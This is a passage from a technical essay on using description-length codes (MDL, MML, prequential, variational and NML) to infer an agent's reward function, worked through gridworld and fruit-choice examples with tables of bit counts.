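log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, m) + bits to name the moves.

The first two terms add up to exactly the length of the enumerative code, which specifies how many errors there were and then where they occurred, so averaging over every possible error rate takes the same number of bits as stating the count of errors. The third term is the number of bits needed to specify which move the system made when several were equally good, or which wrong move it chose.

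A device, in the same world, picks its move according to what is in the cell ahead and the direction it last moved. That makes 24 possible contexts, each with its own move probabilities, and the researchers average over these with a flat prior too. They then compare the two mixtures, starting from even odds. Converted to bits, the lengths are:

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
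| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Turning at each wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Changing goals midway | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

Describing the direct route to the magenta balloon as the work of an agent takes about 10 fewer bits than describing it as the work of a device, which gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have got there. A reactive rule describes turning at walls in less than half the bits needed to describe the triangle as an agent that wants to avoid them. (The posterior printed for this case implies a gap of about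 25 bits and the lengths imply 37, so one of the figures must be wrong, but both favor a device.) Neither description compresses the random moves, which would take 200 bits at 2 bits each.

The trajectory with a change of goal needed a different mixture. Much of the route was an error when judged against any single balloon, so the agent description took 132.9 bits, far more than the device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore averaged over sequences of goals, with a prior probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching at step t. This reduced the agent description to 43.7 bits. If the agent never switches, allowing for switches adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits by step t.

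They report that this switching prior does not work well with the integral over ε. This is probably because the closed form needs a single count of errors, and under switching the count depends on which goal the agent had at each step. So they went back to a grid and averaged over 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1. They warn that the grid may become too coarse after a few hundred steps. The spacing rule for two-part codes gives a similar figure. For an agent that errs once in a hundred moves, the best spacing shrinks to 0.02, the same as the grid's, after about 300 moves.

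These are scripted trajectories in one small world, so they illustrate the method but don't show how often it is right. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, raise the same limitation. They train a classifier to recognise policies close to optimal for some reward function. This is easier to compute in larger settings, but it doesn't produce a description length for the behaviour.

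### When the code changes the ranking of goals

With four balloons of equal weight, each goal takes the same 2 bits to state, so the ranking of goals depends only on how well they predict the moves. If every goal has one best move in each position, any sensible error code ranks the goals by their number of errors. Take a system that departed from one goal twice in 20 moves and from another four times. Leaving aside the bits that say which wrong moves it made, the first goal wins by 4.7 bits under a flat prior on ε, by 5.0 under Jeffreys' prior and by 6.3 with ε fixed at 10%. The margins differ, but the order does not. (Under a flat prior the order reverses for goals with error rates above 75%, the rate for random moves, since a system that always avoids a balloon is also predictable.)

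The margins matter when the goals have different description lengths. If the first goal took 5.5 more bits to state than the second, the analyst would select the first goal with ε fixed at 10% but reject it under either of the other two codes.

Goals differ in length once Orseau and colleagues extend the theory from four balloons to every goal that a computer program can express. The natural prior weight for a goal whose program is ℓ bits long is 2^(−ℓ). For devices, they consider the speed prior, which also penalises a program for its running time. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so almost any system could end up looking like an agent. To compensate, they suggest lowering the weight of a goal, for example from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ).

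They offer this as a rough correction to the comparison between agents and devices, and did not use it in the experiments. It also affects the comparison between goals. Each extra bit in a goal's program now counts as two, so a goal whose program is 10 bits longer has to explain the behaviour 20 bits better. A fixed penalty on all agents would not have changed the ranking of goals. Doubling ℓ favours simpler goals, although nothing in the argument about planning time implies that simple goals are more likely.

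### A mixture as a sequence of predictions

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given the ones before:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a mixture's description length is the total number of bits it uses when it predicts the choices one at a time. The predictions have a simple form for the fruit example. Under Jeffreys' prior, the probability that the agent takes the next apple is

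(apples taken so far + ½) / (apples offered so far + 1).

Accepting the first apple has a probability of 1/2 and takes 1 bit to code. If the agent accepts it, accepting the next has a probability of 3/4 and takes 0.42 bits. Accepting 18 in a row takes 2.92 bits, and if the agent then refuses two, the refusals take 5.25 and 3.74 bits. If the refusals had come first, they would have taken 1.42 bits together, and the 18 acceptances would have taken 10.49. The total is 11.91 bits in either order, because the choices are independent under every reward function in the family.

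Grünwald and Roos interpret this to mean that an analyst who picks the family with the shortest mixture code is picking the one that best predicted the choices, each from the ones before it. The procedure resembles cross-validation, in which statisticians test a model on data they held back, except that it always predicts later choices from earlier ones. The two-weight family has more to estimate, so its early predictions are worse. If the record were half as long, with the same rates of taking, its lead under Jeffreys' prior would be 0.25 bits instead of 1.62.

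Users of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can also use the chain rule to estimate the missing denominator. After each choice, they can sample rewards from the posterior, average the probabilities that those rewards give to the next choice, and add the negative logarithm of that average to a running total. The final total estimates the mixture length. This method needs a new round of sampling for every choice, which takes a lot of computation when each round already involves planning.

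### Fitting to the past and coding the next choice

Prequential coding (from "predictive" and "sequential") takes less computation than averaging over reward weights. It fits a single reward function to the choices so far and uses it to code the next choice. The sender does not have to transmit the fitted weights, because the receiver has already decoded the same choices and can repeat the fit. The statistician Philip Dawid and Rissanen both proposed this method in 1984.

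The fit needs smoothing because, after one apple is taken, the best-fitting probability of taking the next is 1, so encoding a refusal would take infinitely many bits. Adding half an acceptance and half a refusal to the counts prevents this and gives exactly the Jeffreys predictions. Grünwald and Roos note that such an exact match is special to choices among a fixed set of outcomes. In other models, plug-in and mixture codes usually behave similarly but not identically, and the order of the data can then affect the total code length.

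Updating less often has the same effect, and analysts have to do it when their models need a lot of computation. Suppose the analyst codes the first 10 apple and 10 berry choices as fair coin flips, fits the weights once with the same smoothing, and uses the fit to code the other 20 choices. The agent takes 6 berries in each half.

| When the agent refused its two apples | One weight | Two weights | Shorter code |
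|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first half | 35.32 | 33.43 | Two weights |
| Both in the second half | 38.21 | 39.17 | One weight |

The agent made the same number of each kind of choice in both cases, and only the order differs. If it took every apple in the first half, the two-weight fit then gives too high a probability to taking apples, and the later refusals take many more bits to encode. An analyst who believes that the agent's preferences are stable should average over several orders. If the agent may have been learning or changing its mind, the original order carries information that shuffling would hide.

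### Rewards computed by neural networks

A neural-network reward model takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. The softmax rule converts the difference between the numbers for two options into a choice probability, so anyone who can train the network can also use it for prequential coding. They train it on the first batch of choices, record how many bits it takes to encode the next batch, add that batch to the training data and repeat. The total number of bits is a valid description length for the choices, provided that sender and receiver share the network's initial state and training procedure. This method doesn't require a grid over the weights, which may number in the millions.

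The training procedure is therefore part of the code. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) show that two training algorithms can give different lengths for the same data and the same starting network. For example, a faster learning rate might produce a better final model but worse predictions early on. They consider this dependence desirable, since some procedures do extract information from data more efficiently than others. In reward inference, comparing two reward networks also means comparing how they learn, so the analyst has to hold the procedure fixed or vary it deliberately. The paper also recommends using the same data order for every model, or averaging over orders.

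The starting network acts as a prior. A network already trained on other agents' choices may need few bits to learn a new agent's preferences. This is legitimate as long as the earlier training data did not include the record being coded.

An analyst needs only the total code length to compare reward families. Researchers who also want the length of the learned model usually subtract the bits needed to code the same data with the final model, and treat the remainder as the model's share. In the fruit example with Jeffreys predictions and exact final fits, the remainder is 3.00 bits for one weight and 5.03 for two. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area under the loss curve above the final loss, and calls the method a heuristic because the prequential code has no separate part for the model.

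Yang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, this remainder is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, when the weights are coded using the distribution that the training procedure produces. The condition is that the training labels are at least as probable under the trained model as they are given only that training ended with those weights. It tends to hold when a network fits its labels almost perfectly.

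This condition can fail when choices are inconsistent. The best two-weight fit gives the fruit record a probability of 2^(−28.80). But someone who knew only those exact weights could infer that the agent had taken 18 apples and 12 berries. Only 190 × 125,970 records have these counts, so the fruit record's probability given the counts is 2^(−24.51). The theorem therefore does not apply to the fruit example, and may not apply to other reward models trained on noisy choices.

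In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the remainder correlated with how much worse image classifiers did on new pictures than on their training pictures. The correlation was 0.92 across 540 networks trained on a standard set of small photographs. On a harder set, three of the 99 networks had a negative remainder, which cannot bound any description length. All three had fitted their training data poorly.

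Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a prequential estimate to predict which features a network will rely on. Their networks classified handwritten digits as small or large. They could use a digit's shape or its colour, which was simpler to learn but less reliable. In theory, a network should move to the more complex feature once there is enough data for the better predictions to save more bits than the longer model adds, just as the second fruit weight is worth including only when the record is long enough. The researchers also added watermarks, which predicted the label well but took many bits to learn. Across all settings, the predicted and observed amounts of data at the switch had a correlation of 0.976.

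If reward networks behave in the same way, one trained on few choices might learn a simple stand-in for what the agent values. But both groups tested image classifiers, not reward models, and Donoway and colleagues' paper offers theory and toy models about fine-tuning language models. In one of the toy models, a rule that saves a fixed number of bits in only a small fraction of situations adds little to the average saving. In reward inference, a preference that matters greatly in rare situations could therefore have almost no effect on the description length.

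### Variational codes

A variational code stays closer to the mixture. The analyst chooses a distribution q over the weights, usually from a family that is easy to compute with, and the description length is

KL(q ‖ prior) + average bits for the behaviour when w follows q.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how much q differs from the prior. It is smaller than the codeword length for any one exact weight, because the sender can use spare message bits to pick a weight at random from q, and the receiver recovers those bits after decoding everything.

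For the apple choices on the two-bit grid, the code length is 12.06 bits if q puts all its probability on a weight of 3, the same as the two-part code. Splitting q evenly between 1 and 3 gives 11.99 bits. The best q is the posterior, with about 22% on 1 and 78% on 3, which gives 11.71 bits, the same as the mixture.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, study variational codes for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They acknowledge that the choice of prior over network weights seems arbitrary, and look for codes that match the best possible two-part code up to a constant that does not depend on the data. That constant can be large, so the guarantee is little help with a decision that depends on a bit or two, such as the choice between the fruit families.

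Their experiment was on parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and did not involve reward models either. They first set a transformer's weights by hand to a solution that took about 870 bits to describe and was always right, even on longer strings than those in the training data. A transformer trained from random weights on the same variational objective also got every training example right, but its weights took about 2.8 million bits to describe, and it was right on only 60% of the longer strings. Training did not find the hand-set solution, even though that solution had a much shorter code length.

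The same failure could mislead someone comparing reward networks. The code length from training is only an upper limit on the shortest length the family can achieve, so a family that contains a short and accurate description of what the agent wants may still score worse than another because its optimiser got stuck.

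## From a winning family to one reward function

The refined codes rank the two-weight family first for the forty fruit choices, but they do not select a weight within it. A robot that shops for the agent needs a specific value for an apple, so the analyst needs another rule for choosing the weight. Statisticians disagree about what that rule should be.

### Three values for an apple

The most familiar rule, maximum likelihood, picks the best-fitting weight, which is 2.20 for apples. Two other rules adjust the likelihood by √I, where I is the Fisher information. If the agent takes an apple with probability p, I is proportional to p(1 − p).

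Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, choose the estimate that maximises

likelihood × prior / √I.

The apple choices have likelihood p¹⁸(1 − p)². With a flat prior on the weight, dividing the likelihood by √I gives a multiple of p^17.5 (1 − p)^1.5, which peaks at odds of 17.5 to 1.5, or a weight of 2.46. Multiplying by √I instead moves the peak to odds of 18.5 to 2.5, or a weight of 2.00.

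| Rule, with a flat prior on the weight | Apple weight | Berry weight | Chance of taking an apple | Bits for the apple choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the likelihood by √I | 2.46 | 0.43 | 92.1% | 9.46 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.20 | 0.41 | 90.0% | 9.38 |
| Multiply the likelihood by √I | 2.00 | 0.39 | 88.1% | 9.43 |

The three apple weights fit the record almost equally well, and their predictions differ modestly. Offered one apple or four berries, the agent takes the apple 68%, 64% or 61% of the time, depending on the rule. The differences also shrink with more choices. Makalic and Schmidt show that the gap between the Wallace–Freeman and maximum likelihood estimates shrinks as 1/n. Their leading term gives a gap of 0.22 for the apples, and the actual gap is 0.26. With ten times as many choices at the same rate, the gap would be 0.02.

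### The argument over codewords

The estimates differ because the methods assign codewords to the grid cells differently. Wallace and Freeman give each cell a codeword whose length depends on the prior probability inside it. Their cells are wider for stronger preferences, so under a flat prior the cell around a weight of 2.20 holds more probability than one around 0. Its codeword is therefore 0.74 bits shorter, which pulls the estimate away from zero.

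Grünwald and colleagues call this an oversight. If the grid has N values and the prior is flat, the sender can give every value a codeword of log₂ N bits, and any other code makes at least one codeword longer. The spacing then affects only the loss from rounding. Making this loss equal everywhere keeps the worst case small, and again requires a spacing proportional to 1/√I. The remaining terms are the likelihood and the prior, so the best single value is the posterior mode. With a flat prior on the weight, this is the maximum-likelihood weight, 2.20.

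They then look for the small interval of fixed width that has the most posterior probability. An interval contains more values where the grid is denser, in proportion to √I, and each value has its own codeword. The estimate therefore maximises likelihood × prior × √I, which gives 2.00. The original rule divides by √I instead.

The weakness of this correction is that codewords of equal length on an uneven grid no longer express a flat prior. A flat prior between −4 and 4 puts 25% of its probability on weights between −1 and 1, whereas equal-length codewords on this grid put about 37% there. Grünwald and colleagues defend their code by arguing that each grid value's probability stays proportional to the prior density there. But an analyst who thinks all weights in the range are equally likely has good reason to prefer codewords that match each cell's prior probability.

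Their two rules also depend on the scale. Suppose the analyst keeps the same flat belief about the weight but calculates with the probability of taking an apple. The posterior mode then corresponds to a weight of 2.83, and the rule that multiplies by √I gives 3.50. The Wallace–Freeman estimate is 2.46 on both scales because, as Makalic and Schmidt explain, the Fisher information term makes it invariant under smooth changes of coordinates.

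### Predictions from small samples

Grünwald and colleagues tested the three rules on six small public data sets, including iris measurements and heart-disease records. They used naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They also tested a fourth method, which averaged over all parameter values with Jeffreys' prior, as a mixture code does. In 10,000 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, no method was clearly best at classifying held-out cases.

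The methods differed more when they had to predict every feature of a held-out case. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave the case, so lower scores are better.

| Data | Divide by √I | Posterior mode | Multiply by √I | Average over parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, a tenth of the training data | 4.34 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 3.60 |
| Iris, all of it | 3.20 | 3.17 | 3.14 | 3.07 |
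| Heart disease, a tenth | 12.99 | 12.95 | 12.90 | 12.41 |
| Heart disease, all of it | 11.75 | 11.74 | 11.73 | 11.67 |
| Lymphography, a tenth | 19.27 | 19.27 | 19.25 | 16.78 |
| Lymphography, all of it | 15.85 | 15.89 | 15.90 | 14.73 |

Multiplying by √I usually did best among the three single-value rules, except on the full lymphography data. But averaging did better than all three on every data set, usually by more than they differed from one another. So a robot that only has to predict the agent's choices may do better to keep the whole posterior distribution than to pick one weight carefully.

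The fruit example shows why multiplying by √I may have helped. Under Jeffreys' prior, the mixture gives the next apple a probability of 18.5/21, or 88.1%, which is exactly the probability implied by a weight of 2.00. On the weight scale, this rule therefore produces a single weight that gives the same prediction as the mixture.

The analyst can also get all three apple weights from the Wallace–Freeman rule alone by changing the prior. A flat prior on the weight gives 2.46, Jeffreys' prior gives 2.20, and a flat prior on the probability of taking an apple gives 2.00. Makalic and Schmidt prove more generally that Jeffreys' prior cancels the leading difference between the Wallace–Freeman and maximum likelihood estimates, and that, for a broad class of models, a prior proportional to the determinant of the Fisher information reproduces David Firth's bias-reducing correction.

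Maximum likelihood tends to exaggerate strong preferences. For an agent whose true rate of taking apples is 90%, the leading-order bias over 20 choices is about 0.22. The Wallace–Freeman rule with a flat prior on the weight doubles this bias, and Firth's correction removes it. Makalic and Schmidt studied the Weibull distribution, a model of waiting times whose shape parameter maximum likelihood overestimates. In their simulations with 20 observations, the Wallace–Freeman rule with the priors they chose had a much smaller bias than maximum likelihood. Whether the rule reduces or increases bias therefore depends on the prior.

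### Why a code for a family may give no estimate

A year after that comparison, Wallace and Dowe questioned in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* whether refined codes can yield estimates. They examined complete coding, their name for Rissanen's method of recovering the unused codewords of a two-part code.

Suppose the sender uses complete coding and halves the spacing of the grid. Naming a value takes one more bit, but each value now covers about half as many records, so the second part becomes at least one bit shorter. Halving the spacing again may save more bits and never adds any. The process stops only when each value covers records that carry identical information about the parameter, such as all records with 18 apples taken. The result is equivalent to the enumerative code, and all 190 of these records get codewords of the same length whether the sender writes 2.20, 0 or −3. Because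 the weight is now only a label for the count, code length can't be used to choose which number to report.

Wallace and Dowe accept the shortened code for choosing between families, which is what MDL was designed for. They object to treating it as a source of good estimates, and cite Grünwald and colleagues among those who appear to do so. Their warning about complete coding is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument for equal codewords, because that argument concerns only the first part of the message.

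An analyst who wants an estimate can leave the second part incomplete, which makes the code only slightly longer. For 1,000 yes-or-no trials, Wallace and Dowe put an ordinary two-part code at an average of 0.175 nats, or about a quarter of a bit, longer than a mixture code with the same flat prior.

They also doubt that choosing a family should come first, since the division into families can be arbitrary. If polynomials are grouped by degree, x²³ is simpler than x³², but x³² takes fewer multiplications to compute. Similarly, a reward rule that an apple is worth two berries could be a family of its own or a single line inside the two-weight family. In minimum message length, the analyst looks for the best fully specified model, regardless of how the candidates are grouped.

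According to Grünwald's *Review of 'Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length'* (2006), most Bayesians would choose an estimate by its consequences, but Wallace wanted a general rule because he insisted that people sometimes have to estimate without a clear utility function. When the analyst knows how the estimate will be used, the usual Bayesian advice seems better. For example, a shopping robot can pick the purchase with the best average result over the posterior without anyone having to settle on 2.00 or 2.46.

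### Weights and noise that trade off

None of these rules can choose between reward functions that predict exactly the same behaviour. For example, weights of 2.2 and 0.4 at a noise level of 1 imply the same choices as weights of 22 and 4 at a noise level of 10. Coding the noise level as a third parameter, instead of fixing it at 1, adds d bits to a crude code with d bits per parameter and doesn't improve the fit to the record.

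The crude code may also strongly favour one version. Suppose the analyst writes weights as multiples of 0.2 and noise levels as whole numbers, and encodes them all with Rissanen's integer code. Without sign bits, the version with a noise level of 1 takes 11.6 bits and the version with a noise level of 10 takes 29.6. This 18-bit gap corresponds to odds of about 250,000 to 1, and it comes entirely from the longer codewords for large numbers, not from the agent's behaviour.

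A redundant noise level leaves the NML complexity unchanged, and it affects a mixture only if it changes the prior on behaviour. A flat prior on both weights from −5 to 5 gave a total of 34.28 bits. Suppose the noise level is now equally likely to be 1 or 10. If the range of weights widens to −50 to 50 when the noise level is 10, the ratios of weight to noise level keep the same distribution and the total is still 34.28 bits. If the range stays at −5 to 5, the total rises to about 35.2 bits because half the prior probability now falls on nearly indifferent agents.

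### Rewards along the way

In sequential tasks, reward functions can look quite different and still be equivalent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour unchanged. One such change, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

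reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which the agent devalues later rewards. Along any route the added terms cancel except at the start and the end. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other kind of change is safe unless one knows more about the environment.

Suppose an agent walks from a gate to a path and from the path to a tree, where the task ends. At the gate and on the path, it can either move forward or wait. The discount factor is 0.5 and the noise level is 1.

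| Move | Sparse rewards | Dense rewards | Waiting penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the gate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Walk from gate to path | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Wait on the path | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Walk from path to tree | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The dense rewards come from applying potentials of −2 at the gate and 2 on the path to the sparse rewards. The waiting penalties come from potentials of 2 at the gate and 4 on the path. The tree always has a potential of 0.

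With the sparse rewards, walking on from the path is worth 4. Waiting there for one step halves that to 2, so the difference is 2. At the gate, walking on is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, so the difference is 1. With the dense rewards, walking on from the path is worth 2 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the difference is again 2. At the gate, walking on is worth 4 and waiting is worth 3, so the difference is again 1. The waiting penalties give the same differences. So under all three reward functions, the agent walks on 73% of the time at the gate and 88% on the path.

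Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that this limit is general. Even complete knowledge of a softmax agent's behaviour in one environment determines its reward only up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same.

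### The choice between equivalent tables

A crude code still ranks the three tables. If it uses one bit per entry to mark whether the entry is zero, and four more bits for each non-zero value, the sparse rewards take 8 bits, the waiting penalties 12 and the dense rewards 20. But a code whose length grows with the sum of the rewards' absolute values reverses the top two, because that sum is 4 for the sparse rewards and 3 for the waiting penalties. NML cannot break the tie between the tables because it assigns codewords only to behaviour.

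Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make this kind of choice deliberately. They take a learned reward function, search the versions that differ from it only by shaping, and show the user the simplest. In a 10 by 10 grid world, they added several kinds of shaping, including random potentials, to a reward for reaching one square, and recovered something close to the original each time. The results stayed noisy for reward functions learned from demonstrations or comparisons, which suggests that those functions contained errors that shaping could not remove.

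Jenner and Gleave measure simplicity in several ways, including the average size |r| of the rewards and the average of log(1 + |r|), both of which are meant to favour tables with few non-zero entries. In the gate example, the average size is lowest for the waiting penalties, but the logarithmic version is lowest for the sparse rewards. They recommend computing the best version under several measures and letting the user choose among them, which is sensible when the aim is readability.

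The ranking gives no evidence from the agent's behaviour about what the agent wants, because all three tables assign the same probability to any given record. The odds between them therefore stay at their prior values however long the analyst watches. But when two families make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh a few bits of difference in how the analyst codes them. A preference for sparse rewards is a convention unless other evidence supports it, such as knowledge that the agent's designers usually reward only the final goal.

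Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for agents whose planning is also unknown. They consider pairs of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions, and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. They argue that for any pair that describes a person sensibly, another pair of similar complexity has the opposite reward and a planner that seeks low reward. In the fruit example, an agent with weights of −2.20 and −0.41 that tends to choose the option with lower reward behaves exactly like the agent that likes fruit.

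Some of the simplest pairs are degenerate, such as a planner that looks only one step ahead paired with a reward for whatever the person does. The waiting penalties come close to this, because an agent that ignored the future would make the same choices under them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language and that their result fails in contrived languages, so part of their argument is informal. In the examples here, the analyst avoids the problem by assuming the softmax rule with a positive noise level and a known discount factor, but the fruit choices cannot confirm that assumption.

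### When equivalent rewards come apart

The choice between equivalent tables matters when someone uses a table in a new situation. Suppose a robot adopts one of the three reward functions but is more patient than the original agent, with a discount factor of 0.9. With the sparse rewards, it walks on from the gate 59% of the time. With the dense rewards, it can collect 1 at every step by waiting at the gate. Waiting is worth 10 in the long run and walking on is worth 4.8, so the robot leaves the gate less than 1% of the time. The behaviour differs because the potentials cancel only for a discount factor of 0.5.

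A change in the environment is less of a problem, as long as the analyst extends the rewards correctly. Jenner and Gleave point out that shaping preserves the ranking of policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Suppose a shortcut opens from the gate to the tree, with the discount factor back at 0.5. With the sparse rewards, reaching the tree this way is worth 4, and the agent takes the shortcut 79% of the time. The equivalent entry in the table of waiting penalties is 2. But someone who reads that table as "walking is free and waiting is bad" would enter 0 and predict that the agent takes the shortcut only 42% of the time.

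Moving reward between the results of an action is riskier. Suppose wind blows the agent back to the gate on half its attempts to reach the tree. A reward of 4 for arriving and 0 for being blown back has the same average as 0 for arriving and 4 for being blown back, so the two reward tables cannot be told apart from the agent's behaviour. If the wind drops and every attempt succeeds, the action earns 4 under the first table and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on the result of an action, the learned table can imply any average reward for actions whose transition probabilities have changed.

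Watching the agent learn may not identify a single reward function either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with different estimates of long-run value.

A different kind of data, noisy comparisons between fragments of behaviour, can help. Skalse and colleagues show that an unlimited supply of these comparisons determines the reward for every possible transition. For example, someone might compare one step from the gate to the path with one step of waiting at the gate. If they apply the softmax rule to the rewards within each fragment, they prefer walking 50% of the time with the sparse rewards, 88% with the dense rewards and 73% with the waiting penalties. This relies on the person's errors following the softmax rule, since the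 frequency of those errors reveals how far apart the rewards are.

### Redundant parameters and the learning coefficient

Redundant parameters also break the formulas for the number of bits that a parameter needs. Take the apple choices with both a weight and a noise level to fit. At a weight of 2.2 and a noise level of 1, the Fisher information matrix is approximately

| | Weight | Noise level |
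|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.80 | −3.96 |
| Noise level | −3.96 | 8.71 |

The matrix's determinant, 1.80 × 8.71 − 3.96², is zero up to rounding. The matrix is singular because multiplying the weight and the noise level by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged, so the record provides no information about that factor.

The Wallace–Freeman estimate would now divide by zero, and the best cell would be infinitely long. Rissanen's approximation to the NML complexity takes the logarithm of an integral that is now zero, so it gives minus infinity, although the true complexity for 20 choices is still 2.65 bits. Makalic and Schmidt leave singular information matrices to future work.

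When a parameter is redundant, the shortcut of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter still gives a total, but the total is wrong. For the two-weight family and 40 choices, the total was 34.12 bits. Adding a redundant noise level raises it to 36.78 bits, above the 35.11 bits for one weight at a fixed noise level. The analyst would then reject the two-weight family because of a parameter that changes none of its predictions.

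Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace the parameter count with a quantity from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics for such models. They measure the volume of parameter values whose predictions are within a small tolerance ε of the truth, where ε is the expected number of extra nats per observation. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

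They then construct a two-part code in which a hypothesis has a shorter codeword if it occupies more of this volume. With n observations the right tolerance is proportional to 1/n, so naming a hypothesis takes about λ log n. More exactly, they prove that the code's excess over the true distribution is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that describes the shape of the region. The proof assumes that the family contains the true distribution and that no outcome has a probability too close to zero.

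In an ordinary model with d parameters, the region is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2, which gives the usual formula. A redundant parameter stretches the region into a valley and lowers λ to (d − 1)/2. For apples, berries and a noise level, λ is therefore 1 instead of 3/2, and the redundant parameter no longer adds ½ log n. This construction assigns codewords to predictions, so the code does not identify which point in the valley is the agent's reward.

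The learning coefficient can also depend on the agent. Suppose the analyst writes the apple weight as a × b, where a is how sweet apples are and b is how much the agent likes sweetness. If the agent likes apples, the good values lie along a curve, with λ = ½ and m = 1. If it is indifferent, they lie near a cross where either a or b is zero. λ is still ½, but m is 2, so the description is shorter by log log n.

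The code measures volume in the parameters, so its length also depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike the NML code length. An analyst who wants to rule out dislike of apples could use a non-negative weight w, or write w = a². For an indifferent agent, λ is ½ with w and ¼ with a. With 40 choices, the leading term is 2.66 bits with w and 1.33 bits with a, although the two versions allow the same predictions and have the same NML complexity. Equal steps in a give values of w that are crowded near 0, so measuring volume in a amounts to a prior that favours weak preferences.

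Nobody can calculate λ exactly in large networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones. Urdshals and colleagues did this for the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of levels needed for each weight grew linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 for the models they plot. This supports using the estimate to compare how many bits trained networks need, and a reward network could be measured in the same way. But the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values, so they are too rough to settle a comparison as close as the one between the fruit families.

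## Testing whether the selected reward depends on the code

No selection holds under every possible code, because an analyst can get any reward function selected by giving it a short enough codeword. But the analyst can check whether a selection holds under every code that someone could reasonably have defended before seeing the choices. The check has five steps.

1. Write down the reward families and the noise rule before looking at the choices.
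2. Find the best fit of each family and take the difference. For the fruit record, this fit gap is 32.45 − 28.80 = 3.65 bits.
3. For each code, work out how many bits the larger family adds elsewhere in the description, including any loss from rounding. The larger family wins if it adds less than the fit gap.
4. Vary the precision, the range, the scale and the prior, one at a time. For prequential codes, vary the order of the choices too.
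5. Report the winner and the margin under each code, together with a prediction for a choice outside the record.

The noise rule belongs in the first step because it determines which rewards can explain the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), for example, defines the set of compatible rewards separately for three models of how rewards lead to actions. An analyst who changes the noise rule and the code together cannot tell which changed the result.

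### The fruit example under sixteen codes

| Code | One weight | Two weights | Shorter | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid from −4 to 4, two bits per weight | 34.50 | 34.64 | One | 0.14 |
| Same range, three bits | 36.26 | 34.94 | Two | 1.32 |
| Same range, four bits | 36.57 | 36.89 | One | 0.32 |
| Same range, eight bits | 40.45 | 44.80 | One | 4.35 |
| Grid from −16 to 16, cells 1 wide | 38.26 | 38.94 | One | 0.68 |
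| Equal cells in probability, two bits | 36.49 | 32.92 | Two | 3.57 |
| A codeword for every possible fraction | 37.81 | 37.58 | Two | 0.23 |
| Calculated spacing, −4 to 4 | 35.83 | 34.21 | Two | 1.62 |
| ½ log₂ 40 bits per weight | 35.11 | 34.12 | Two | 0.99 |
| NML | 35.56 | 34.11 | Two | 1.45 |
| Mixture, flat prior on probability | 35.02 | 33.30 | Two | 1.72 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 35.45 | 33.83 | Two | 1.62 |
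| Mixture, flat prior on weights from −20 to 20 | 37.89 | 38.27 | One | 0.38 |
| Mixture, flat prior on weights from −100 to 100 | 40.21 | 42.91 | One | 2.70 |
| One refit halfway, both apple refusals early | 35.32 | 33.43 | Two | 1.89 |
| One refit halfway, both apple refusals late | 38.21 | 39.17 | One | 0.96 |

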